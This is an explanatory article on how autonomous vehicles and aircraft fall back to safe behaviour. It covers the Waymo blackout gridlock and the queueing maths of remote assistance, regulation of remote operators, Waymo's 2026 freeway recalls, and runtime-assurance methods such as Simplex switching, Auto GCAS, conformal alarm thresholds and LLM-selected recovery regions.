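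Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small. Its main fix gives the cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark intersections "more decisively", with fewer confirmation requests.

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. A car that stops and requests confirmation at a confusing intersection is behaving as its designers intended, and hardly anyone notices if only one car does it. But the company also had to plan for all of its cars doing it on the same evening.

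Smith is more critical of the cars. He has argued for four years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, and he thinks a system that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs at Level 3. He also points out that if the mobile networks had failed during the blackout, no operator could have answered, and that a fix only for power cuts would not help much after an earthquake.

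### How a backlog stops a fleet

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the jam can grow so quickly. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and 20 operators. During a blackout, each moving car sends 6 requests an hour and, after each one, stops until it gets an answer. Each request takes 1 minute of an operator's time.

The operators can answer 20 × 60 = 1,200 requests an hour. If all 1,000 cars were moving, they would send 6,000. Cars therefore stop faster than operators can release them, and the number of moving cars M falls until the two rates match:

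6·M = 1,200, so M = 200

The other 800 cars are standing still. Operators release 1,200 cars an hour, so each stop lasts an average of 800/1,200 of an hour, or 40 minutes, including the one minute of help. The car then drives for an average of 10 minutes before it stops again.

The number of stopped cars rises quickly. If t is the time in hours since the blackout began, the number is about 800·(1 − e^(−6t)). That gives 315 cars after 5 minutes, 506 after 10 and 760 after half an hour. A manager who notices the problem after 10 minutes and then calls in extra staff is too late to prevent most of the buildup.

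| Change to the example | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Time stopped per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 40 min |
| Half a minute per request | 400 | 600 | 15 min |
| 3 requests per hour | 400 | 600 | 30 min |
| 50 operators | 500 | 500 | 10 min |
| 100 operators | about 910 | about 90 | about 1 min |
| 1 request per hour | about 980 | about 20 | about 1 min |

The last row could be an ordinary day, on which 20 operators are plenty. A backlog begins once each moving car sends a little over 1.2 requests an hour. At 1.5 requests, 200 cars are standing still. A company can therefore run for years with short waiting times and no warning of how close it is to the limit.

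Companies rarely publish how many remote assistants they employ. Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive of Cruise, said in November 2023 that Cruise had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that its cars received assistance 2 to 4% of the time. At 4%, 20 cars keep an assistant busy 80% of the time, which leaves little spare capacity. One assistant for 20 cars is the ratio in the table's row with 50 operators, where half the fleet ends up stopped.

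Waymo's choice to reduce the number of requests to operators helps more than any realistic amount of hiring would. But it also removes some second opinions in places where they are among the most useful, such as a street with no working lights and pedestrians crossing at will. Whether that is safe depends on how often operators had been correcting the cars rather than agreeing with them, and Waymo's account does not include that figure.

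A fleet operator can also act before the queue forms. Once waiting times pass, say, one minute, it could stop accepting new trips and send cars to park before they reach the next dark signal, since a parked car can wait 40 minutes without harming anyone.

The calculation is optimistic in assuming that a car can drive away once an operator answers its request. Smith noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. If operators answer requests in order of arrival, they may spend time on boxed-in cars when releasing the one at the front would free five. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting requests can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone, and suggests that companies treat their cars as parts of one system. People can also cause such jams on purpose, which is covered later under attacks.

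### What the law requires of operators

Germany regulates the remote person most closely. According to Kröger and Brettin, this technical supervisor checks the maneuvers the stopped car proposes and accepts one. If the car requests an alternative, the supervisor suggests one, which the ADS carries out only if it accepts the suggestion. The rules set out the supervisor's qualifications in detail but don't clearly define where the job begins and ends. Switzerland has similar rules, except that when the ADS cannot move the car, only a driver at the scene may do so.

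German law also requires the car to put itself into an MRC when it reaches its limits. Brettin and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear whether the car may instead continue with remote help, as in the construction site example. Read cautiously, the law requires the car to stop first. A separate German regulation permits remote driving of vehicles with no ADS. The company must define where and in what conditions it will operate, including network coverage, and equip the vehicle to perform an MRM. The regulation does not specify how the MRM function should work.

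In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the licensed operator, responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle is in charge. In 2025 the government announced that pilot services would run from spring 2026 and that the full system would follow in the second half of 2027. The British Standards Institution has also published guidance on remote operation, BSI Flex 1886, which is not law. Brettin and colleagues quote its requirement that remotely operated vehicles have enough self-driving capability to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) safely when the link fails. They also quote its warning that a straight-line stop is "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

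California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024 and applicable from July 2026, focuses on contact with the emergency services. It requires companies to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials, to fit cars with a device through which responders can talk to a remote person, and to direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official message. If the law had applied in December 2025, the 53 minutes on hold would have been hard to defend. But directing cars to leave would do little if they were already gridlocked, because they would have nowhere to go.

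Texas requires less under Senate Bill 2807 of 2025, which makes companies get state authorization to run commercial driverless services. A company must certify that its vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition if the automated driving system fails, and supply a plan with instructions for first responders on how to contact a support specialist and move a vehicle. The law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for most traffic rules, and does not specify how remote assistants should make decisions.

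### California's freeway ban of November 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from all freeways starting November 11, 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101. Another had driven briefly on the shoulder of Highway 280 as it tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then withdrew from freeways in its other markets too.

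The problem had occurred before. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes six events in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo says the cars failed to recognize the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The June update improved recognition and made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. Alongside the update, Waymo provided more remote assistance for cars that had entered one. It began to resume freeway service on June 25.

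*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision or injury. On November 19, Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the defect was entering a closed freeway lane and continuing to drive in it, and Waymo was still working on a remedy.

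Fallback behavior seems to have been only a secondary factor. Neither the DMV's stated reasons nor the reported recall cites an MRM, a slow operator or a lost connection as a cause. The cars mostly failed before any fallback began, because a system that does not recognize a closed lane will not slow down or call for help. The second half of the defect, continuing to drive, does concern the car's reaction. But the two fallback measures in the June remedy, slowing and remote assistance, help only after the car has detected a problem, and by then it may already be among the workers.

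A recall from May 2026 shows the opposite fault, in which the car detects the hazard but reacts too mildly. In a report filed with NHTSA (2026), Waymo says that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they could not cross.

The second recall of November 19 concerned hand signals. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, then something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision occurred. Waymo completed the software update for this recall on November 6. For closed freeway lanes, the interim remedy is to keep the whole fleet off the freeway. The company restricts the ODD itself, so this remedy requires no judgment from the car or a remote operator.

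## How does switching to a verified fallback controller work?

A person inside a vehicle needs seconds to take over, and a remote operator sometimes needs minutes, which is too slow for many emergencies. A second controller on board can take over in a fraction of a second. Runtime assurance (RTA) is an architecture that uses this kind of switch. An unverified function, such as a neural network, controls the vehicle most of the time. A trusted monitor watches that function and switches to a trusted controller before it is too late for that controller to keep the vehicle safe.

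### From Simplex to an aviation standard

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the idea to 1998, when Seto and colleagues proposed the "Simplex architecture" as a safe way to upgrade control software while it runs. In 2001 Lui Sha, one of Seto's co-authors, applied it to aircraft and described it as using simplicity to control complexity. A complicated controller operates the system, and a simple, well-verified one protects the system from the complicated controller's errors. A bug in the complicated controller then reduces performance but not safety, provided the simple controller is correct and takes over in time.

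Aviation has a particular need for verified fallback controllers. Conventional certification requires engineers to show that flight software does what its requirements specify and nothing else. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, points out that nothing in a neural network's code can be traced to design requirements, so engineers cannot rule out unintended behavior this way.

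NASA and the US Air Force developed a system that keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. According to Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, the US Federal Aviation Administration heard of this work and saw it as a way to certify autonomous functions. A working group at ASTM International, a standards organization, then wrote the approach down as F3269, which ASTM published in 2017 and revised in 2021.

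### The parts of an RTA system

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) divides the system into five parts. A part is "assured" if there is enough evidence that its developers worked with acceptable rigor.

| Part | What it does | Assured? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Performs the task, for example by steering a drone from camera images | No |
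| Input manager | Checks incoming data and passes on only what the other assured parts can rely on | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Evaluates the behavior of the aircraft, the complex function or both, and selects which output to use | Yes |
| RTA switch | Passes the selected output, and only that one, to the aircraft | Yes |
| Recovery function | Generates commands intended to keep the aircraft in a safe state | Yes |

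The input manager is the main component that handles anomalous inputs. Among other methods, it compares independent measurements using a known model of the aircraft's behavior. For example, if the height from satellite navigation jumps by 50 meters in one second while the accelerometers register no climb, at least one of the measurements is wrong.

The safety monitor can track the aircraft's motion alone, without examining the complex function. It can then detect a dangerous course whether the cause is a dirty lens, an unfamiliar scene or a programming error. Such a monitor reacts late, but that is acceptable as long as the recovery function can still bring the aircraft back to safety. A monitor that also checks the complex function's inputs and outputs can react earlier, but it will also react to some anomalies that would have done no harm.

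A human can also serve as either the complex function or a recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a learned autopilot for small aircraft. A recovery function takes over if the autopilot attempts an unsafe maneuver, and the pilot can still disconnect everything and fly by hand.

The assured parts must meet the level of assurance that the complex function's task would normally require. If that is level A, the strictest in aviation, the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet level A. RTA keeps the same standard of proof but applies it to parts that should be simpler, and it lets a developer update the neural network later with little new certification work.

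Whether those parts are simpler depends on the task. Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. They probably can for avoiding a mountain, which takes only a terrain map and a few equations of motion. But a monitor that must detect pedestrians in city traffic is itself a perception system, with many of the same problems as the one it checks.

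ASTM also allows the complex function to operate only at operating points where a monitor can detect its misbehavior and a recovery function can deal with it. If a drone's recovery function can land it only in winds of up to 10 m/s, the designers must build a better one or keep the drone on the ground in stronger winds, even if the neural network flies well in them.

### When the monitor has to switch

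The safe set contains all the states in which the system is within acceptable limits. For a drone flying toward a wall, this means every state in which it has not touched the wall. Switching at the edge of this set would be too late, because the drone would already be hitting the wall.

The recovery set is the smaller set of states from which the recovery function can keep the system safe using the information that remains reliable. The monitor has to switch to the recovery function before the drone leaves this set. This example assumes that the drone's position and speed readings are correct; the next section covers what happens when they are not.

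Let x be the distance to the wall. By the stopping-distance formula, with speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the drone is in its recovery set if

x ≥ v·t + v²/(2a)

At 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², the drone travels 3 meters during the delay and 12.5 meters while braking. It must therefore switch at least 15.5 meters from the wall.

| Speed | Delay | Braking | Latest switching distance |
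|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 15.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 0.6 s | 4 m/s² | 18.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.0 s | 4 m/s² | 22.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 28.0 m |
| 5 m/s | 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 4.6 m |

Doubling the delay moves the boundary of the recovery set 3 meters farther from the wall, while halving the braking deceleration moves it 12.5 meters farther. A drone 10 meters from the wall and approaching at 10 m/s is still in the safe set but has left the recovery set. It will brake over the last 7 meters and hit the wall at about 6.6 m/s.

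The figure of 15.5 meters also assumes that the speed stays constant during the delay. But the complex function is still in control then, and it may be giving bad commands. If it accelerates the drone toward the wall at 4 m/s² for those 0.3 seconds, the drone reaches 11.2 m/s and needs 18.9 meters in total to stop, so a careful designer would use the larger figure.

The monitor also works in steps. If it checks ten times a second, the drone flies a meter between checks, so the monitor has to predict the state the next command will lead to and switch if that state lies outside the recovery set. In the 2017 edition, ASTM listed the delays a designer has to add up, including the time needed to process the sensor data, make the decision and start the maneuver. The resulting trigger threshold lies inside the hard limits, which ASTM calls "predefined bounds". An RTA system is operating normally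 when the drone crosses the threshold, but crossing a predefined bound counts as a failure of the system.

For a drone and a wall, the recovery set can be written in one line of algebra, but for most real vehicles engineers can only approximate it. If the approximation is too large, the monitor switches too late, while one that is too small keeps the vehicle safe but makes it switch to the fallback controller more often than necessary.

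### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A safety filter leaves the complex function in control and changes its commands as little as necessary. The usual tool is a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the region the system must not leave and zero at its edge. The filter picks the command u closest to the requested one, meaning the one that minimizes (u − u_requested)², subject to

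dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

Here γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The condition lets the remaining margin shrink quickly while it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero.

For the drone, ignoring the delay, the margin is h = x − v²/(2a). If u is the acceleration toward the wall, the condition becomes

u ≤ a·(γ·h/v − 1)

Suppose γ is 1 per second and the complex function commands a steady 10 m/s. At 22.5 meters from the wall, h is 10 meters and the limit on u is zero, so the filter doesn't change the command. If the drone were still flying at 10 m/s at 17.5 meters, the filter would make it brake at 2 m/s². If it were still flying at that speed at 12.5 meters, the filter would make it brake at the maximum of 4 m/s². A Simplex system with no delay would pass the command through unchanged until 12.5 meters, then brake at the maximum.

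The filter is smoother, and it lets the complex function go on steering around the wall while the drone slows. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list its drawbacks:

- Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated vehicle with limited braking and steering is still an open problem.
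- The filter has to solve an optimization problem in every control cycle, and for some vehicles nobody can guarantee that it will finish in time.
- Sometimes no permitted command satisfies all the constraints.
- Near the boundary, the corrections can switch on and off rapidly, which is called chattering and wears out motors and actuators.

Jäger and colleagues argue for Simplex, and the last complaint also applies to a badly designed switch. They also consider blending, which outputs a weighted average of both controllers' commands. The two commands can cancel out, so if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the vehicle can drive straight into it.

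A further weakness of a filter is that it stays as close as it can to the complex function's command, even though a command computed from a corrupted image may not be worth preserving. A filter therefore seems better suited to a planner that is competent but occasionally too aggressive, and a switch to one whose inputs are corrupted. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining them, with a filter for individual bad commands and a full switch when the assumptions behind the learned controller no longer hold.

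### Giving control back

A recovery can be temporary or terminal. In a terminal recovery, the recovery function keeps control until the flight ends. This is simple to verify, but it means a half-second glitch can end the mission. In a temporary recovery, the monitor returns control to the complex function.

Returning control at the same boundary where the monitor took it away would cause chattering, so the return condition has to be stricter, as with the hysteresis described earlier for slowing and stopping. Jäger and colleagues use a quantity V that measures how far a robot is from its intended path and heading. They prove that their recovery controller always reduces V once it is below a value c, and they give control back only when

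V ≤ α·c, with α between 0 and 1

V grows with the square of the deviation, so if α = 0.5, for example, the robot has to return to within 71% of the distance at which V equals c.

This condition concerns only the vehicle's state, but the cause of the switch has to be gone as well. If a monitor switched controllers because the camera image was bad, a robot that returns to its path with the camera still dirty will soon leave the path again. In Cofer's design for an aircraft that taxis by camera, a separate monitor checks whether the images resemble the network's training data, and the system uses this check to recover from a temporary slowdown or stop.

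ASTM's 2017 edition noted that repeated recoveries in one mission may indicate that the complex function is not working properly. A sensible rule would be to make the recovery terminal after, say, the third activation.

### How fighter aircraft avoid the ground

The best-known RTA system is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American fighter aircraft, in which the pilot takes the place of the complex function. Pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or fixate on a target, and then fly a working aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says ground collisions account for about half of all F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

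The system uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map. An engineer quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine says the system builds a profile of the highest points ahead and constantly recalculates the path the aircraft would take if it started to recover now. If that path would hit the profile, the system commands the recovery. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is at a safe altitude, according to Asia Times.

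This is the drone's switching rule in three dimensions. For an aircraft diving at an angle θ over flat ground, which pulls up with a constant acceleration a after a delay t, the height it loses is

v·t·sin θ + (v²/a)·(1 − cos θ)

Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft flies at 250 m/s, takes 1 second to begin its pull-up, and then pulls up at 40 m/s². It has to start recovering at about 67 meters in a 10-degree dive, 334 meters in a 30-degree dive, and nearly 1,000 meters in a 60-degree dive. A fixed trigger at 1,000 meters would interrupt every low-level flight, while one at 67 meters would be far too late in a steep dive.

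Recalculating the path is also the main way the system avoids activating needlessly. It waits until the last instant, by which time a conscious pilot would normally have pulled up. Pilots can also override it (Defence Blog). Waiting leaves a small margin for error, so the calculation has to account for uncertainty in the map, the position and the predicted path. Hook and Skoog include all three, along with integrity checks before the system commands and executes the maneuver.

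The system has a good record. The U.S. Air Force reports that 103 test flights, ending in 2010, produced 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If the tests resembled real emergencies, that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.2%. The system entered service on F-16s in 2014 and on F-35s in 2019. AFRL credited it with saving 10 F-16s and 11 pilots, with the most recent save in July 2020, so the total has probably risen since. Counting a save requires judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but that is hard to dispute when the pilot was unconscious. AFRL does not report how many activations were unnecessary.

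More air forces are adopting the ground collision avoidance system. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported plans to fit it to the US Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers. In December, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported that Israel's F-16s will get it too.

Auto GCAS has advantages that a car's recovery function lacks. Mountains do not move, and a map of them can be checked in advance. Climbing is also almost always safer than hitting the ground, while a car has no equally safe direction to go.

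Guarding against several hazards makes the design harder because their monitors can request conflicting maneuvers. Hook and Skoog describe a NASA drone with separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft, airspace boundaries and forced landings. The terrain monitor might request a turn that would take the drone out of its permitted area. A component called the "Moral Compass" then picks the maneuver that prevents the worst consequence, ranking human life above the aircraft and the aircraft above the mission.

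### Runtime assurance around learned controllers

Cofer's team at the aerospace company Collins tested RTA on a neural network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centerline using camera images. The monitors also estimated the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and the system used whichever of these estimates had the highest confidence. The system could then keep the aircraft at normal speed, slow it or stop it. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway.

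The team trained a network only on morning images, then ran it at four in the afternoon to provoke errors. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft on the pavement. The system could handle this anomalous input because its monitors do not all depend on the same camera. The presentation does not report how often the system stopped needlessly.

Jäger and colleagues tried to reduce needless switching on a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 meter of its path on a sidewalk. The robot can recover from different positions on a left-hand bend than on a right-hand one. A monitor that ignores the bend may allow only positions that are recoverable on every possible bend, so it switches early. Their monitor calculates the curvature ahead and looks up the matching set of recoverable positions, which engineers computed in advance. It also has more than one recovery controller, and the learned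 controller may continue as long as at least one of them could still return the robot to safety.

The system kept the robot within its limit when researchers injected faults, and it also protected a controller trained to imitate examples. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. However, predicting one step ahead was enough only in a simulation that used the same equations as the proof. Part of the guarantee therefore rests on testing, because the researchers needed a more realistic simulation to find out how far ahead the monitor must look when the robot does not behave exactly like its model.

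Other designs let the safe and complex controllers cooperate. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes limited information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks. The paper applies such cooperation to perception. Cooperation can reduce interventions, but errors can spread through every connection between the trusted and untrusted parts. For this reason, Nagarajan and colleagues insist that designers protect the assured parts, above all the safety monitor, from corruption by unassured data.

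### When a safe command ruins the mission

A command can be immediately safe and still make it impossible to finish the job. Suppose a delivery drone with 20 minutes of battery misidentifies a landmark and takes a long detour. It never comes near an obstacle, so a monitor that checks only for collisions does not intervene. After 15 minutes, the drone no longer has enough charge to get home.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, studied this problem with simulated cars that had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach a goal on a limited fuel budget. They injected faulty commands that made the car skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste fuel. Their monitor predicts the effects of each command several steps ahead. If a command would make the car unsafe or unable to finish its mission, the monitor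 rejects it, and a fallback controller keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, current moment only | 44% | 30.3 |
| Driving safety and mission, predicted ahead | 73% | 5.4 |

Each figure comes from 108 runs, and the completion rates have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The Simplex monitor, which had no information about checkpoints or fuel, detected none of the mission faults. The monitor in the third row detected 41% of the faults and intervened about 30 times per run, but usually too late to save the mission. The drone's rule also applies here, with "the mission is still possible" in place of "the drone has not hit the wall".

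Cars completed 52% of missions when the monitor predicted one step ahead and 72% when it predicted four, but predicting eight steps ahead raised the rate only to 73%. In a smaller test of 36 runs, a neural network trained for highway driving completed 28% of missions alone, 25% with a monitor for driving safety and 75% with the mission-level monitor.

Without injected faults, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands. The rate varied with how far ahead the monitor looked, but there was no clear trend. The completion rates in this test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few runs.

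With the mission-level monitor, 30 of the 108 missions still failed, even though the fallback activated in all 30. In 24 of them the car also broke a driving safety limit, so more than a fifth of all runs became unsafe with the monitor in place. Tsai and Hariri mainly blame the weak fallback controller. They offer no proof that it can keep the car safe starting from the states in which it takes over, so switching to it doesn't guarantee safety.

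## Can a fallback be guaranteed when perception itself has failed?

In the previous section's example, a drone flying toward a wall at 10 m/s had to switch to its recovery function at least 15.5 meters from the wall. The monitor can apply that rule correctly only if its distance estimate is right. If the estimate comes from a camera and a neural network, fog can make it wrong by any amount. More generally, runtime assurance assumes that the monitor can determine the safety-relevant state from its measurements (Al-Eryani, 2026, *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*).

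A guarantee is still possible if the vehicle prepares its fallback while perception works, and can then carry it out without perception.

### Keeping an escape route open

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a method for guaranteeing a fallback when perception has failed. In model predictive control (MPC), a computer plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

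The method of Sinha and colleagues separates the estimates that may fail from the measurements that remain accurate, which they call the fallback measurement. For instance, a drone may need its camera to find its position, while its internal sensors still measure its tilt and velocity.

The designers then look for a recovery set, which is a set of states where a simple controller can keep the vehicle using only the fallback measurement. A drone that has landed in a field is in such a set because it can stay there without an obstacle detector.

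Most of the time the vehicle is outside this set, so at every step the planner computes two plans. One continues the task. The other uses only the fallback measurement and must end in the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, whatever the wind does and for any perception error up to a limit the designers choose. Both plans begin with the same command, so if the alarm comes one step later, the vehicle is already on the fallback plan and can follow the rest of it.

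Suppose, for example, that a taxiing aircraft must stay within 6 meters of the centerline, and its camera gives its sideways position to within 1.3 meters and its heading to within 7 degrees. The fallback is to brake in a straight line. If the aircraft appears to be pointing straight ahead and brakes at 1 m/s² from 5 m/s, it rolls 12.5 meters and may drift up to 1.5 meters sideways, so its estimated position must be within 3.2 meters of the centerline. From 10 m/s, it rolls 50 meters and may drift up to 6.1 meters, so no estimated position guarantees that it stays within the limit, and it has to taxi more slowly.

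Sinha and colleagues also simulated a drone that had to cross a road and could land on either side but not on the road. With their method, the drone stayed able to land on the near side, slowed down, and crossed once it had a feasible path to the far side. With a planner that looked for a fallback only after the camera failed, the drone came down on the road.

### Setting the alarm from recorded failures

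The escape route works only if the alarm sounds by the time the perception error exceeds the chosen limit. Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns an imperfect anomaly score into an alarm with a bounded miss rate. Engineers run the vehicle in the new conditions with its true position available, and record the anomaly score when the error first exceeds the limit in each run.

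Suppose they collect 50 such scores and sort them. If the next fault arises under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 51 gaps below, between and above the recorded ones. If the alarm sounds whenever a score is at or above the fifth-lowest recorded one, it misses the fault only when the fault's score is in one of the five lowest gaps, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%. This probability is the same for a poor detector, but a poor detector will raise more false alarms.

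In general, the probability of missing a fault is at most

r + 1/(n + 1) + D

Here r is the risk setting, n is the number of recorded faults, and D measures how much the faults in service differ from the recorded ones, from 0 (same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). Even when D is zero, a miss rate of 1% requires about 100 recorded faults, and a miss rate of one in a million requires about a million. The miss rate applies only to trips with a fault, so if one trip in 10,000 has a fault, a 1% miss rate means one missed fault per million trips.

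Recording failures is difficult, so some researchers calibrate monitors on successful runs instead. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) does this, which limits how often the monitor interrupts a successful run but gives no limit on missed failures. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) calibrates on failures, using 50 unsafe simulated flights. In 500 test flights, the miss rate stayed below the guaranteed limit. However, the monitor was designed to warn only 0.25 seconds ahead, which is enough time for an automatic recovery but not for a pilot to respond.

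### The taxiing experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested the whole method in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator. They trained a network on 40,000 images from clear mornings to estimate an aircraft's position and heading on a runway. When rain began 20 seconds into a run, the estimates immediately became inaccurate, and without a fallback the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs shown.

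They then calibrated the alarm on 100 runs in varied weather and tested it on 900 more. The anomaly score came from a second network that compresses and rebuilds each image, and does so badly when the image is unfamiliar. The miss rate stayed within the bound at every risk setting, and false alarms were close to zero for permitted miss rates as low as 5%. With the permitted risk at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which the fallback stopped the aircraft would otherwise have ended in failure.

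The result is impressive for only 100 extra runs, but the calibration and test runs drew their weather from the same distribution, so D was zero by design. The safety condition covered only the edge of the runway, so an aircraft stopped on the runway met it even if another was about to land there. The method also has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm.

### When the planner keeps retrying

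Many newer robots use a learned planner to propose actions and a separate gate to reject unsafe ones. If the gate rejects every action, the planner may propose new ones. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), for example, describes a sequence of fallbacks: stop, back up, replan with more candidates, and request human help.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how retrying can get a bad proposal past a gate. Suppose the gate wrongly admits 5% of bad proposals, and every proposal the planner makes is bad. The planner submits them one after another and carries out the first that passes. If the gate's errors are independent, the probability that one passes within k tries is 1 − 0.95^k.

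| Bad proposals tried | Errors independent | Errors always coincide | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% | 50% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% | 100% |

A real gate probably falls between the independent and coinciding cases, because it checks every proposal against the same sensor data. For this to happen, the planner only needs to keep producing varied proposals, and it need not be malicious.

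Their remedy is to certify a whole set of actions before evaluating any proposal. The gate computes which states the vehicle could be in, given its measurements, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. Suppose the drone is 18 to 24 meters from the wall and must begin braking at 15.5 meters. Flying on for 0.2 seconds brings it 2 meters closer, which is safe throughout that range. Flying on for 0.5 seconds is safe from 24 meters but not from 18, so the gate excludes it. The planner can retry any number of times, because a bad action can pass only if the set itself is wrong.

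Wan and colleagues prove that this protection holds for any planner, including one that an attacker controls or that engineers replace during operation, as long as the planner has no other route to the motors and the fallback is itself sound. A rule that waives the check when the planner is highly confident would break the guarantee. The range of possible states must also contain the true value of every component at once. If a vehicle's state has 13 components, each with an independent 95% interval, all 13 intervals are correct together only 51% of the time.

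### When two situations look alike

Certifying a set cannot supply missing information. Suppose low sun blinds a car's camera, and the lane ahead may be clear or may contain a stopped truck. Continuing at full speed is safe in the first case and not in the second. Wan and colleagues prove that every gate then obeys

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

In this example, ᾱ is an upper limit on the probability that the gate certifies a set containing an unsafe action when the truck is there. β is an upper limit on the probability that it refuses to let the car continue when the road is clear. δ is the distance between the distributions of sensor data in the two situations, from 0 if they are the same to 1 if the gate could always tell the situations apart.

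The proof uses the fact that the gate's decision depends only on the data, so its probability of admitting "continue" can differ between the two situations by at most δ. If that probability is at most ᾱ with the truck, it is at most ᾱ + δ without it. With δ = 0.1 and ᾱ = 0.01, the gate lets the car continue on a clear road at most 11% of the time. A better algorithm cannot raise this limit, but another sensor can, by increasing δ.

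Safe operation is still possible despite this limit. Engineers may be able to rule out the dangerous case in advance, for example by keeping other vehicles off a private track. The car can also choose an action that is safe in both cases, such as slowing down early enough to stop before the truck. If no such action exists, it must switch to a separately verified fallback.

### Letting a language model choose the fallback

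Staying within a recovery set may not be enough if its designers overlooked a hazard. A flat roof is a good emergency landing site for a drone unless the building is on fire. Several research groups therefore use language or vision models to judge what a scene means.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) extends Fallback-Safe MPC in a system called AESOP. A small, fast model compares each observation with past experience. If the observation is unusual, a large language model assesses whether it is dangerous and, if so, selects a recovery region. While the language model runs, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach every available region, and usually slows down.

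In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the region the model had chosen. The success rate was 23% when the planner prepared a fallback but ignored the model's delay, and 15% when it planned only after detecting danger. The simulation allowed the language model up to 1.5 seconds to respond. On real drone hardware, queries with step-by-step reasoning averaged 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4. At its average speed of 2.5 m/s, the simulated drone would fly 47 meters in 18.9 seconds. Newer models may be faster, but the proof requires a maximum delay, which is hard to guarantee over a mobile network.

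The proof also covers only whether the vehicle can reach the chosen region, not whether the choice was wise. In a test on written descriptions of air taxi flights, GPT-4 assessed 90% of anomalies correctly but dismissed 11% of the dangerous ones.

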